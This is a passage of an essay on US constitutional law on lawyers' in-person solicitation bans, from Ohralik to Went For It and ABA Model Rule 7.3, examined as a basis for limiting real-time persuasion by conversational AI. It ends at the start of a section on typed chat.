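# In-person solicitation bans and real-time persuasion by conversational AI

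## The ban on in-person solicitation and the reasons for it

Lawyers in the United States may advertise in newspapers and write to people who could use their services, but states may forbid them to walk up to an injured stranger and offer to take the case for a fee. Lawyers call this in-person solicitation. Solicitation is an offer of services or goods that the seller starts and directs at a particular person, whereas an advertisement goes out to the public and each reader decides whether to respond. The model conduct rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, still prohibit live in-person solicitation where financial gain is a "significant motive", as the ABA Journal's *Out of Bounds* (2026) reports.

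The ban on in-person solicitation applies even when the lawyer tells the truth, although the same offer in the same words is lawful in print. The US Supreme Court accepted this distinction in 1978, largely because live talk can push a person into deciding before she has had time to reflect, compare or take advice. Companies can now sell to people or persuade them one at a time using conversational AI, meaning a system built on a large language model that replies in real time by text or voice and adapts to what the person says. To judge whether the reasons for the ban also justify limits on such systems, one has to know what those reasons were and how much evidence the judges had for them.

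### Commercial speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, but it long gave sellers little protection. In 1942 the Supreme Court let New York ban handing out commercial handbills in the street, and in 1951 it upheld a conviction under a local ordinance against selling magazine subscriptions door to door.

The decisive change came with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia treated it as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist to advertise prescription drug prices. The customers who sued had a practical grievance, since forty tablets of one drug cost anywhere from $2.59 to $6.00 at different shops in Richmond. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, held that the Constitution protects even a message as simple as "I will sell you the X prescription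 drug at the Y price". Lawyers call speech that proposes a transaction commercial speech. Much of Blackmun's reasoning concerned listeners. He wrote that buyers have a right to receive price information, and that the poor, the sick and the old need it most. Virginia feared that price advertising would damage the profession and that customers would choose badly. Blackmun called this approach "highly paternalistic" and preferred to assume that people will see their own best interests "if only they are well enough informed".

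The ban on solicitation is a bet that this assumption sometimes fails. Information helps a buyer who has time to use it.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on advertising by lawyers. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona (1977)* recounts that two Arizona lawyers, Bates and O'Steen, had truthfully advertised routine legal services in a newspaper. Arizona's conduct rules barred lawyers from publicizing themselves in newspapers, on radio or television, or through display advertisements in the telephone directory. The state bar wanted to suspend each man for a week, but the Arizona Supreme Court only censured them because they had broken the rule in good faith to test it. In *Bates*, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the discipline. The majority explained that commercial speech serves the interest of individuals and society in "informed and reliable decisionmaking".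 The justices expressly left open what a state could do about lawyers who solicit clients in person, in hospital rooms or at accident sites.

U.S. courts judge restrictions on commercial speech by a four-step test from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which concerned a New York order that barred electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. A court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If it fails this step, the speech gets no protection. Otherwise, the court asks whether the government has a substantial interest at stake, whether the restriction directly advances that interest, and whether it goes further than the interest requires. New York's order failed the last step because the state could have pursued its substantial interest in saving energy with a narrower rule.

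Political speech gets far more protection than commercial speech. Courts usually judge limits on it under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and few restrictions survive. The justices in *Central Hudson* reasoned that government can regulate the content of sales talk more freely because sellers know their products well enough to check their claims, and because the profit motive makes regulation unlikely to deter them from advertising.

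### The lawyer at the hospital bed

Within a year, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question *Bates* had left open, in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978). The ugly facts of the case made it easier to decide than it might have been.

Ohralik had practiced law for over 25 years. On February 13, 1974, while collecting his mail in Montville, Ohio, he learned that Carol McClintock, a young woman he knew slightly, had been hurt in a car crash eleven days earlier. He telephoned her parents, then visited them and suggested that they hire a lawyer. Her mother said the decision was up to Carol, who was 18. He went to the hospital, where Carol lay in traction, told her he would represent her, and asked her to sign an agreement. She said she would have to discuss it with her parents.

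On the way back to the McClintocks' house he stopped to photograph the accident scene and picked up a tape recorder, which he hid under his raincoat. At the house he read through the family's car insurance policy. The driver who hit Carol was uninsured, but a clause in the McClintocks' policy would pay up to $12,500 each to Carol and her passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert. The parents told him that Carol had phoned to say he could go ahead. Two days later he returned to her bedside with a contract that gave him one-third of any money she recovered.

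Wanda Lou was also 18 and had not finished high school. Ohralik came to her home uninvited on the day she left the hospital, again with the recorder hidden. He said he had a "little tip" for her and explained the insurance clause. When he asked whether she was going to file a claim, she replied that she did not really understand what was going on. He offered to represent her for a third of the money, assured her it would not cost her anything, and told her to show her agreement by saying "O.K.", which she did. He later testified that most of his clients communicated with him about that much.

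The next day, Wanda Lou's mother tried to cancel the agreement, telling Ohralik by telephone that she and her daughter did not want to sue anyone or have him as their lawyer. He insisted that the agreement was binding. The insurance company would not release Wanda Lou's check while he claimed to represent her, and he demanded $2,466.66 to give up his claim. He told the disciplinary board that he would drop it, but then sued her for the money, and a court dismissed the suit. Another lawyer charged Carol $900 and concluded the settlement that brought her the full $12,500. She then paid Ohralik $4,166.66 to end his suit against her for breach of contract.

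Ohio's conduct rules barred a lawyer from recommending himself to a layperson who had not sought his advice. They also barred him from accepting work that grew out of unsolicited advice, with exceptions for close friends, relatives and former clients. The disciplinary board recommended a public reprimand, but the Ohio Supreme Court suspended Ohralik indefinitely. He appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court on free speech grounds. He argued that he had told two people about their legal rights and about a lawyer who could pursue them, just as the advertisement in *Bates* had done. All eight justices who took part voted to uphold the suspension.

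### Seven reasons

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority in *Ohralik*, gave seven reasons for the ban, unnumbered and scattered through the text and footnotes.

1. Live solicitation demands an immediate answer. An advertisement leaves the reader free to act on it or not; a lawyer in the room "may exert pressure and often demands an immediate response". Powell added in a footnote that immediacy has cost other kinds of speech some of their protection as well.
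2. The person has no time to compare or reflect. Someone who says yes from a hospital bed has not asked what other lawyers charge. Powell thought in-person solicitation as likely as not to discourage such comparison, and so to damage the informed decisions for whose sake *Bates* had protected advertising.
3. The person hears one side of the case, and nobody is present to answer it. The traditional First Amendment remedy for bad advice is good advice. Powell saw little value in that remedy when neither the bar nor the family has any chance to step in.
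4. A trained persuader faces a distressed layperson. The lawyer is a professional in "the art of persuasion", and the other party may be injured, upset or unfamiliar with the law. Such a person may trust the lawyer whatever his qualifications, and whether or not she needs one.
5. The person did not seek the approach and cannot easily avoid it. The reader of an advertisement can look away. Someone with a visitor at the bedside may find it hard to escape even a well-meaning one, and Powell counted the intrusion on her privacy as a harm even when nothing else follows.
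6. There is often no witness and no public record. Anyone can read an advertisement, regulators included. A private conversation may leave only two people who know what happened, one of them perhaps too upset at the time to recall the details later.
7. The speaker has a financial interest in the answer. A lawyer who solicits a case may put his fee ahead of the client, perhaps without meaning to, and settle a good claim too quickly or push a weak one too far. Powell conceded that this can happen in any legal representation. He would say only that he could not rule out a special problem where the lawyer had solicited the work.

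Powell did not rank these reasons or say how many it takes to justify a ban. Ten years later, in a case about lawyers' letters that appears in the UMKC School of Law's *Targeted Direct Mail*, the Court reduced them to two factors. One was the danger of overreaching (taking unfair advantage of someone) and related abuses, and the other was the lack of public scrutiny.

The seven reasons also don't all fit the facts equally well. Carol put Ohralik off, telephoned her parents, and signed two days later. Reasons 1 to 3 fit what happened in Wanda Lou's living room much better than what happened in the hospital room, although Carol was the one in traction. Wanda Lou's family did manage to intervene within a day. After that, she was hurt by Ohralik's refusal to let her go.

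One of these conversations complicates reason 6, because Ohralik taped it. Wanda Lou testified that the tape lacked his opening remarks, in which he told her that he was a lawyer and was willing to represent her. He disputed that, but agreed that he had not switched the recorder on until he was sitting in her living room. Powell thought Ohralik carried the recorder to secure evidence that she had agreed. A recording that the seller starts, keeps and can use against the buyer is a poor substitute for public scrutiny, and may be worse for the buyer than no recording.

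### A rule without proof of harm

Ohralik's best argument was that the disciplinary board had not found fraud, intimidation or undue influence, which is the legal term for unfairly persuading someone weak, dependent or trusting. He called what he had done "pure" solicitation and argued that Ohio could not punish it without showing that it had caused some specific harm.

Powell replied that this misunderstood the state's aim. Ohio's rules were "prophylactic measures whose objective is the prevention of harm before it occurs". Such preventive rules forbid a risky practice without requiring proof of harm in the particular case, just as police can enforce a speed limit without showing that the driver was about to hit someone.

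Powell gave two grounds for allowing such a rule. First, he thought a state could reasonably presume that in-person solicitation by lawyers injures the person solicited more often than not. Second, the harm was hard to prove, for the reasons in point 6, so a state that had to prove it every time would leave solicitation "virtually immune to effective oversight and regulation".

The argument from proof is stronger than the argument from likelihood, which is an empirical claim that Powell had very little evidence for. He noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, had found abuses in door-to-door selling, and reasoned that a lawyer with an injured layperson must be more dangerous than a salesman with a householder. He may well be right, but he cited no study of people whom lawyers had solicited, and no comparison of their outcomes with those of clients who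 had found their own lawyers.

Ohralik conceded that the state had a legitimate and even "compelling" interest in preventing undue influence and overreaching. His brief also accepted that soliciting a physically or mentally ill patient obviously injures that patient's interests, though he had solicited a patient in traction. So the Court never had to decide how much evidence a state needs to prove the danger when its opponent denies it.

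Powell also gave solicitation less constitutional protection because he saw it as a business transaction in which speech is an "essential but subordinate component". He compared it with communications that governments routinely regulate, such as corporate proxy statements and exchanges of price information among competitors. On that view, a court need not review the rule very strictly. Ohio's rules also left lawyers free to give information. Ohralik could have told both women about the insurance clause and urged them to get a lawyer, but he could not use that advice to attract them as clients and then take their cases.

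*Ohralik* predates the four-step *Central Hudson* test by two years and fits it awkwardly. In *Central Hudson*, Powell cited *Ohralik* to show that government may ban communication "more likely to deceive the public than to inform it". But what Ohralik told the women about the insurance policy was apparently correct, and in 1978 Powell had mostly worried about pressure. If pressure counts as deception, a ban on live selling can survive at the first step, and the state never has to show that the ban works or that a narrower rule would not. Otherwise, the state must satisfy the other three steps, which parties disputed in later cases about solicitation by letter and by accountants.

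### Who started the conversation

In footnote 24 of *Ohralik*, Powell distinguished people who seek out a lawyer from those who are solicited. Most people who seek out a lawyer also know little about the law and also meet in person with a skilled talker who wants a fee. But they have already made an initial choice of lawyer, Powell wrote, at least for a consultation. They have picked the time, have had the chance to talk to family, friends or a referral agency beforehand, and have decided whether to come alone. He made a similar point about householders by citing the National Consumer Law Center, which had objected that door-to-door selling takes from the buyer the decision "when, where, and how he will present himself to the market-place".

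This footnote narrows the case for the ban more than its position suggests. Reasons 4, 6 and 7 also apply to an ordinary first consultation, where the lawyer is trained, the meeting is private, and the lawyer stands to make money, yet nobody proposes to ban first consultations. The difference is that the client chooses when a consultation starts and so has time to prepare. Anyone who wants to extend the ban to a chat window that the user opened will have to address footnote 24.

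The ban also does not cover insurance adjusters, who approach the same injured people, often before they have a lawyer, and ask them to sign away their claims. Powell acknowledged that these visits pose many of the same dangers. He noted that the bar mostly has no authority over adjusters who are not lawyers, although courts view the releases they obtain critically.

### The lawyer who wanted no fee

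The U.S. Supreme Court decided a companion case with similar facts, *In re Primus*, on the same day. Edna Smith Primus, a lawyer in Columbia, South Carolina, did unpaid work for the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that brings lawsuits over constitutional rights. In 1973 newspapers reported that pregnant women on public assistance in Aiken County had to be sterilized to keep their Medicaid, the public medical coverage for people with low incomes. Primus spoke to a group of women who had been sterilized and explained their legal rights. In August she wrote to one of them, Mary Etta Williams, to say that the ACLU would like to sue the doctor on her behalf and would represent her for free.

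Shortly after the letter came, Williams went to see the same doctor about her third child, who was ill. The doctor's lawyer was at the office and asked her to sign a release of liability. She signed it, then called Primus to say that she would not sue. Of the two lawyers, only the doctor's had asked her in person for a signature. South Carolina publicly reprimanded Primus for the letter.

Seven justices voted to set the reprimand aside, and only Justice William Rehnquist dissented. Powell wrote this opinion too. He reasoned that the ACLU litigates as a form of political expression and that Primus was acting on her beliefs and stood to earn nothing, so the discipline had to survive "exacting scrutiny". He drew on a 1963 decision that had protected the litigation work of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and treated broad preventive rules as suspect where free expression is at stake.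 The state therefore had to show that Primus had committed the kind of misconduct the rule was meant to stop, and it could not. Her letter misled nobody and barely touched Williams's privacy. It gave Williams time to deliberate, which she used, and it left a document that regulators could read.

The two cases differ in too many ways to serve as a controlled comparison. Ohralik solicited in person and sought a third of the recovery, while Primus sent a letter and sought no fee. Powell gave the larger role to Primus's political purpose, which raised the level of scrutiny and prevented the state from relying on a preventive rule. The use of a letter then made it easy to find that no harm had occurred. Neither opinion decides how the law treats a volunteer who solicits for a cause at someone's bedside and refuses to leave. Still, a legislator who wants to limit live persuasion that sells nothing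 should start with *Primus*, which leaves much less room for regulation than *Ohralik*.

### Marshall's objections

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result in both cases but wrote separately about solicitation that falls between them. He objected less to Ohralik's asking for business than to where and how he asked. Both women were in pain and may have been on medication. Ohralik secretly recorded Wanda Lou and the McClintocks. He also signed up two clients whose interests could conflict, since Wanda Lou's money was to come from the policy that belonged to Carol's family. Marshall contrasted this with "benign" solicitation, in which a lawyer gives truthful advice about a claim that is not frivolous, without coercion or deceit and in a dignified manner, to someone who is emotionally and physically able to decide. Neither *Ohralik* nor *Primus* involved such solicitation, and Marshall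 doubted that a state could forbid it.

Marshall's main concern was that a ban keeps useful information from people. Many never use the legal system because they do not know that they have a legal problem, or cannot find a competent lawyer. He cited Ohralik himself as an example. Ohralik was greedy, but he was apparently right when he told both women that they could collect on the McClintocks' policy even though the other driver had no insurance. Powell answered that Ohio let lawyers pass on this kind of information as long as they did not take the resulting work. The rules did allow this, but it seems unlikely that many lawyers would drive to a stranger's house on those terms.

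Marshall was also unimpressed by the age of the rule. Alabama adopted the first American code of legal ethics in 1887, and the ABA adopted the stricter prohibitions behind the modern rules in 1908. Powell accepted that the ban seems to have begun as professional etiquette, but answered that a poor original motive does not cancel the better reasons a rule may serve today. That answer is logically sound, but Marshall's point was about how much credit the ban should get for its long life, and his history weakens the case for giving it much. The etiquette was based on the assumption of a small, close community in which a good lawyer's name spreads by word of mouth. By the 1970s, that described only the circles in which people already knew lawyers. The ban most burdened clients outside those circles and lawyers who practiced alone or in small partnerships, who typically earned less than those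 in the corporate firms. Marshall noted that some scholars thought the bar had designed the rules to keep recent immigrants out of the profession.

Later writers have made similar arguments for and against the ban. *In Defense of Ambulance Chasing (2011)* calls the surviving ban "senseless" and objects, as Marshall did, that it deprives prospective clients of useful information. *Expanding the Market for Justice (2015)* argues that limits on in-person solicitation do little to achieve their stated goals and that methods less restrictive of speech would achieve them. But the North Carolina State Bar's *Still Odious After All These Years* defends the ban on in-person and telephone solicitation, whether by lawyers or by people they send, as protection for both the public and the profession.

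Marshall thought a state could regulate solicitation without banning it entirely. He cited a Justice Department suggestion that the bar permit all solicitation except when it was false, misleading, undignified or champertous (roughly, when an outsider funds a lawsuit for a share of the winnings). He also cited a proposal before the District of Columbia bar to forbid misleading statements and protect people who had told the lawyer they did not want to hear from him. He rejected the idea that talking to someone in person is a lower grade of speech than printing an advertisement. He wrote that a state could restrict in-person solicitation more heavily only to the extent that the conduct surrounding the speech actually presented dangers the state had a right to prevent.

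## What a state must prove before it bans live solicitation

After *Ohralik*, the Court moved partway toward Marshall's position, though it never overruled the decision. In four cases between 1985 and 1995, it had to decide how far the reasoning extends beyond a lawyer soliciting a client at a hospital bed, and how much evidence a state needs when its opponent denies the danger.

### Newspapers and letters

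In the spring of 1982, a Columbus lawyer named Zauderer ran an advertisement in 36 Ohio newspapers for women who had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and infertility. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and advised readers not to assume that it was too late to sue. He received well over 200 inquiries and filed lawsuits for 106 women. Ohio reprimanded him under the two rules it had used against Ohralik, although the state's disciplinary office agreed that everything the advertisement said about the device was accurate.

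In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), five of the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part held that Ohio could not punish Zauderer for soliciting clients through a printed advertisement. Zauderer had aimed at injured people, as Ohralik had, but Justice Byron White thought print posed less risk than in-person solicitation. He wrote that print usually lacks "the coercive force of the personal presence of a trained advocate" and is unlikely to press the reader for an immediate yes or no.

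Ohio also banned illustrations in lawyers' advertisements. It argued that pictures can work subconsciously, so regulators would struggle to prove that any particular one was manipulative. This resembles Powell's argument that a state may ban a practice when its abuse is hard to prove. White rejected Ohio's argument because the state had cited no "evidence or authority of any kind" that case-by-case enforcement would fail, and the Federal Trade Commission had often identified deceptive images. A legislature that wanted to ban AI persuasion because it works subconsciously would face the same objection.

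Zauderer had promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Ohio won on this point, with six justices agreeing that the state could make him disclose the possible costs. A disclosure rule only has to be "reasonably related" to preventing deception, and White thought the risk of deception here was so obvious that Ohio did not need a survey to prove it. A state therefore needs much less evidence to require a disclosure in a sales pitch than to ban the pitch.

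Three years later the Court considered letters to people the sender knew were in trouble. Shapero, a Kentucky lawyer, wanted to write to homeowners facing foreclosure. His draft urged them, "Call NOW, don't wait," and said, "It may surprise you what I may be able to do for you." Kentucky's reviewers did not find the letter false or misleading, but the rules barred lawyers from writing to people because of a specific event in their lives.

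In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), Kentucky defended its ban on lawyers' solicitation letters by calling the case "*Ohralik* in writing". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan accepted that foreclosure may overwhelm a homeowner and impair her judgment, but he reasoned that she would be just as overwhelmed when she read a newspaper advertisement, which Kentucky had to allow. He therefore asked whether the medium gave lawyers a serious opportunity to exploit her condition. He concluded that "the mode of communication makes all the difference", because she can put a letter in a drawer. If Kentucky feared abuses, he wrote, it could require lawyers to file their letters with a state agency.

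Brennan also held that a state may not forbid a letter because it reaches exactly the people who need it. He was more concerned about personalized letters, because recipients may overestimate how well the lawyer knows their case or think their problem is worse than it is. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought this danger serious enough to justify the ban. She wrote that personalized letters are designed to suggest that the sender knows and cares about the recipient, and that people with little experience of the courts may find them hard to ignore. The majority preferred supervision to a ban. Of the four cases, *Shapero* comes closest to addressing tailored persuasion, in this exchange about a form letter.

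### The accountant who telephoned strangers

After *Zauderer* and *Shapero*, Florida still read *Ohralik* as permission to ban any professional from soliciting business live.

Scott Fane was a certified public accountant (CPA) who gave tax advice to small and medium-sized businesses in New Jersey. He found many clients by telephoning executives he did not know and arranging to meet them, which New Jersey allowed. In 1985 he moved to Florida, where he planned to charge less than the going rate. Florida's Board of Accountancy prohibited "direct, in-person, uninvited solicitation", which it defined as any communication that "directly or implicitly requests an immediate oral response", so the ban covered telephone calls as well as visits. Fane sued. He explained that most businesses stay with the accountant they have, and that a newcomer can win them over only by discussing their needs and his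 services in detail.

In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Fane. At oral argument, Florida's lawyer had called the rule "one specific narrow prohibition", aimed at cold calls. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, started with what buyers lose under such a prohibition. In a live conversation, a buyer can size up the seller, compare the offer with its alternatives and negotiate terms. Kennedy thought this especially valuable for services that vary from one customer to the next, as accounting does. This was a change of emphasis from *Ohralik*, where Powell had written as if live selling mostly got in the way of comparison.

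Kennedy accepted that Florida had substantial interests in preventing fraud and overreaching, protecting privacy, and keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit. But the *Central Hudson* test also requires that a restriction directly advance the state's interest, and Florida had not shown that its rule did. Kennedy wrote that a state cannot meet its burden with "mere speculation or conjecture". It must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "to a material degree".

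Florida had no studies of accountants who solicited business in person, and no anecdotes from the state or elsewhere. It relied on an affidavit from Louis Dooner, a former chairman of the board, who reasoned that a CPA who solicits is "obviously in need of business" and may bend the rules to get it.

The lack of anecdotes weakened Florida's case because accountants were soliciting freely in much of the country. Twenty-one states had no specific restrictions on solicitation, and another 25 and the District of Columbia banned it only when it was fraudulent, deceptive or coercive. Only three other states had a ban like Florida's. If cold calls from accountants did much damage, somebody in the states that allowed them should have noticed. The accountants' national institute had also studied the matter and reported in 1981 that it knew of no empirical data showing that CPAs lose their independence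 from clients they solicit. Other literature suggested that longstanding clients are a greater threat to independence because they have more leverage over their accountant than a stranger does.

Florida then argued that its rule was preventive, like Ohio's in *Ohralik*. Kennedy answered that such a rule is justified only in situations "inherently conducive to overreaching and other forms of misconduct", which depends on the parties and the precise circumstances. Fane's prospects were experienced executives who generally had an accountant already, and so had some basis for judging a new one's claims. They could hang up if they didn't like his first call, and they met him in their own offices at a time they chose. Nobody expected them to hire him on the spot, and they usually checked references and thought about it first. Since the work lasted for years and depended on referrals, high-pressure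 tactics would probably have lost him business. Kennedy added that CPAs, unlike lawyers, are not trained in "the art of persuasion", and that their training stresses independence and objectivity.

Most of these facts about the clients came from Fane's affidavit, which Florida had not contradicted. The Court wanted studies or anecdotes from the state but accepted Fane's account of how his clients behave. That follows from putting the burden of proof on the state, but it makes *Edenfield* weak evidence about how accountants' cold calls go.

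Florida had also argued that these meetings happen in private offices, where regulators cannot easily monitor them. This was the stronger of Powell's two grounds in *Ohralik*, but Kennedy hardly addressed it. He insisted that even a preventive rule must address "what is in fact a serious problem", without explaining how a state should document a harm that leaves no record. Kennedy noted that Fane's conduct gave Florida no example comparable to the one Ohralik's had given Ohio.

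The decision covers only accountants who approach businesses, so it does not settle whether Florida could stop an accountant from phoning a recent widow about her late husband's taxes.

### Where persuasive power comes from

O'Connor was the only dissenter. She had long believed that the Court erred in *Bates*, and she would have let states ban commercial speech that degrades a learned profession even if it harms no listener. She also argued that Florida should win on the majority's own terms, and that argument matters more for conversational AI, which belongs to no profession.

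Justice O'Connor, dissenting in Edenfield v. Fane, saw "no constitutional difference" between banning in-person solicitation by lawyers and banning it by accountants. A lawyer's rhetorical power comes partly from training in advocacy, she wrote, "but more generally from his professional expertise". His certified expertise in a complex subject lets him "overawe inexpert clients", and a CPA has a similar power. She also doubted that business clients are especially hard to overawe, since most American businesses are small and their owners may be no more sophisticated than an individual rich enough to hire a CPA. Fane had described only his own careful clients, but the lower court had allowed every CPA in Florida to solicit any business.

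O'Connor's account of persuasion is more convincing than Kennedy's. A client who cannot judge the advice has to trust the adviser, whether or not the adviser was trained in advocacy. But doctors, mechanics and financial planners also know more than their customers, so a state could use her reasoning to ban most skilled people from selling their services live. Expertise also affects some clients more than others. An executive who can ask his existing accountant for a second opinion is in a better position than Wanda Lou was in her living room. O'Connor would also have required little evidence from Florida, because she thought it was enough that a reasonable legislator could believe in the danger.

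Academic critics have attacked the distinction between lawyers and accountants from both sides. Some agree with O'Connor that the reasons for regulating lawyers' solicitation also apply to accountants, and would let states regulate both. *Expanding the Market for Justice* argues instead that the Court's decisions protect in-person solicitation by lawyers as well, whether or not the lawyers charge a fee.

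Lawyers' conduct rules have also been a poor fit for Kennedy's reasoning. The North Carolina State Bar said its ban covered both Ohralik's kind of solicitation and "the more genteel solicitation of business clients on the country club greens". But a lawyer who solicits a finance director over golf is much more like Fane than Ohralik.

### Thirty days after the accident

Two years after *Edenfield*, Florida defended another solicitation rule, this one for lawyers, and this time it offered evidence. The Florida Bar prohibited lawyers from writing to accident victims or their relatives to seek injury or death cases until 30 days after the accident. G. Stewart McHenry, a lawyer who routinely sent such letters, challenged the rule together with his referral service, Went For It, Inc.

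In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. This time O'Connor wrote the majority opinion and Kennedy wrote the dissent. Three justices who had joined Kennedy in *Edenfield* voted with O'Connor.

The bar submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study. Lawyers were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey of the general public, 54% said that contacting people about accidents violates their privacy. The bar's consultants also surveyed a random sample of people who had received direct mail from lawyers. Of these, 45% thought it "designed to take advantage of gullible or unstable people", 26% called it an invasion of privacy, and 27% said it had lowered their regard for lawyers and the courts. The summary also included hostile newspaper editorials and many pages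 of complaints, including one about a lawyer who wrote to a widow three days after her husband's funeral.

O'Connor found this sufficient, particularly because the challengers had offered nothing to rebut it. She wrote that data did not need "a surfeit of background information", and noted that the Court had let governments rely on studies from other places and, in one case, on history, consensus and common sense. She distinguished *Shapero* on the ground that Kentucky had offered no evidence of actual harm and had sought to ban all targeted letters, whereas Florida only delayed some of them. During the 30 days, lawyers could still advertise on television, on billboards and in the telephone directory.

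Kennedy thought the study "noteworthy for its incompetence". The summary contained no actual surveys, no explanation of their methods and no discussion of results the bar had left out, and it gave few indications of sample size or how the researchers had chosen the samples. Most of the material concerned television and telephone directory advertising. By his count, only 34 pages even arguably dealt with direct mail, and just two of those summarized a study of what Floridians thought of it. When the justices asked the bar's lawyer what a typical injured person receives in the mail, he said he did not know and that it was not in the record.

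These criticisms are largely right. The survey also sampled people who had received mail from lawyers, but who had not necessarily just been in an accident. About three-quarters of them did not call the mail an invasion of privacy. Still, a poor survey that nobody rebutted was more useful to the state than no survey would have been.

The bar's evidence was about people's resentment of the letters. In the lower courts it had also claimed to be protecting victims from undue influence, but it dropped that claim before the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and O'Connor expressly declined to consider it. She reasoned that a letter can hurt a grieving family and damage the reputation of lawyers as soon as somebody opens it, so the bar did not have to show that any recipient had hired a lawyer she would otherwise have turned down. A poll showing that people hate sales calls from AI systems might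 therefore help a state defend a rule that protects their privacy, but it would not show that the calls push people into bad decisions.

### People who never find a lawyer

A ban on soliciting clients also harms people who need legal help, and the justices disagreed about how much. Kennedy pointed out in *Went For It* that evidence and witnesses can disappear quickly after an accident, while insurers' adjusters and investigators remain free to contact the victim. Like Marshall, he thought the burden falls hardest on people who do not know how to find a lawyer. He also noted that Florida already had a narrower protection, which let clients cancel certain contracts with lawyers within a fixed time. O'Connor answered that nobody had found a case in which the 30-day waiting period had caused the harm Kennedy feared. Such harm may go unreported, though, because a person who never learns that she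 has a claim is unlikely to write to the bar about it.

*Expanding the Market for Justice*, by Amy Busa and Carl Sussman, makes the fuller case for live solicitation. It opens with a story about a frightened woman who arrives at a courthouse speaking almost no English. A man speaks to her in her own language and takes her to the lawyer he works for, who represents her. The story ends with a conviction for soliciting business on a lawyer's behalf. Busa and Sussman want to permit in-person solicitation by federally funded legal aid programs and by fee-charging lawyers who mainly serve poor clients. They report that in the early 1990s only half of the low-income families eligible for free legal help knew about it. They also argue that live conversation suits legal services because a client can ask what her own case will cost.

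Their figures show that many people went without help, but not that lawyers soliciting in person would have reached them or treated them well. The testimony in *Zauderer* is more direct evidence on whether solicitation informs people. Two women said they would never have learned of their legal claims without the advertisement. But they saw it in a newspaper, with no one there to press them for an answer, which gives some support to O'Connor's view that other channels can inform people. A newspaper advertisement might not have helped the woman at the courthouse, who might not have been able to read it.

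### Five questions for a ban

A legislator can draw five questions from these cases to ask about any proposed ban on live selling. The cases range from *Ohralik*, where the Supreme Court upheld a lawyer's discipline for soliciting clients in person, to *Edenfield*, where it ruled against Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants.

| Question | *Ohralik* | *Edenfield* | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
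| Who persuades? | A lawyer trained in advocacy | An accountant trained in objectivity | Circumstances |
| Who is persuaded? | Two injured 18-year-olds | Executives who generally had an accountant | Circumstances |
| Who started the contact? | The lawyer | The accountant, but the executives chose when and where to meet | Circumstances |
| Does the seller expect an immediate answer? | Yes, at least from Wanda Lou | A reply on the telephone, but no decision on the spot | Medium and circumstances |
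| What evidence of harm does the state have? | The lawyer's own conduct | None | The harm the state names |

The Court has never said how many answers must favor the state. A ban is easiest to defend when the medium lets the seller press for an answer and the circumstances make the buyer likely to give in. Neither a vulnerable audience nor a live medium is enough alone. Kentucky lost in *Shapero* even though the homeowners were vulnerable, and Florida lost to Fane even though its ban covered live solicitation.

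The fourth question needs care because an immediate reply is different from an immediate decision. Florida's definition of solicitation covered any communication that asked for an immediate oral response, as any phone call does. Fane's prospects had to respond to his call but could take weeks to decide whether to hire him. Wanda Lou had to reply and decide in one conversation. A state that regulates every conversation requiring an immediate reply will cover many harmless conversations along with the dangerous ones.

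The evidence a state needs depends on the harm it says it wants to prevent. Complaints and opinion polls were enough for Florida when it said it wanted to prevent intrusion and protect the reputation of lawyers. A state that wants to prevent pressure should expect to need evidence about decisions, such as whether people cancel or regret agreements more often when they receive an offer in a live conversation than when they receive the same offer in writing. No state gave the Court such evidence in these cases.

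## How lawyers' conduct rules classify chat, text messages and chatbots

The Supreme Court let states ban lawyers from soliciting clients at the bedside but protected letters soliciting people in trouble. It has never decided whether an online chat, which is written but can bring a reply within seconds, is more like the visit or the letter, so bar regulators have had to decide. Most states start from Model Rule 7.3, the ABA's template for rules on soliciting clients, which has no force until a state adopts it. The ABA added real-time typed conversation to the rule's ban in 2002 and removed it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

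### From the telegraph to live chat

The ABA's 1983 rule treated almost any approach to a particular person as solicitation, including a letter. After the Supreme Court protected targeted letters in *Shapero* in 1988, the ABA permitted them but kept its ban on visits and live telephone calls. Alabama's rule still follows the 1983 style, and its definition of solicitation covers contact by telephone, telegraph and fax, according to *State Variations*, a comparison from the American Immigration Lawyers Association.

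By 2000 people were meeting in online chat rooms, and an ABA commission had to decide whether to treat chat like letters or like telephone calls. It decided to treat chat like telephone calls, because chat is interactive and the replies are immediate. In February 2002 the ABA added "real-time electronic contact" to the solicitation ban. Lawyers could still send written or recorded messages, including prerecorded telephone messages, if they labeled them as advertising.

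In August 2018 the ABA replaced this list of media with the phrase "live person-to-person contact". A lawyer may not solicit work by such contact when money is a significant motive. Comment 2, an official note on interpreting the rule, applies the phrase to meetings, telephone calls and any other real-time "visual or auditory" contact between people that leaves no time for reflection. It excludes chat rooms, text messages and other writing "that recipients may easily disregard". John Gleason, who chaired the ABA committee that urged state courts to adopt the change, gave the reason in *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules* (2018). He wrote that texts and tweets let the reader pause and put less pressure on her to answer quickly or at all.

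### Why typed chat came to count as a letter

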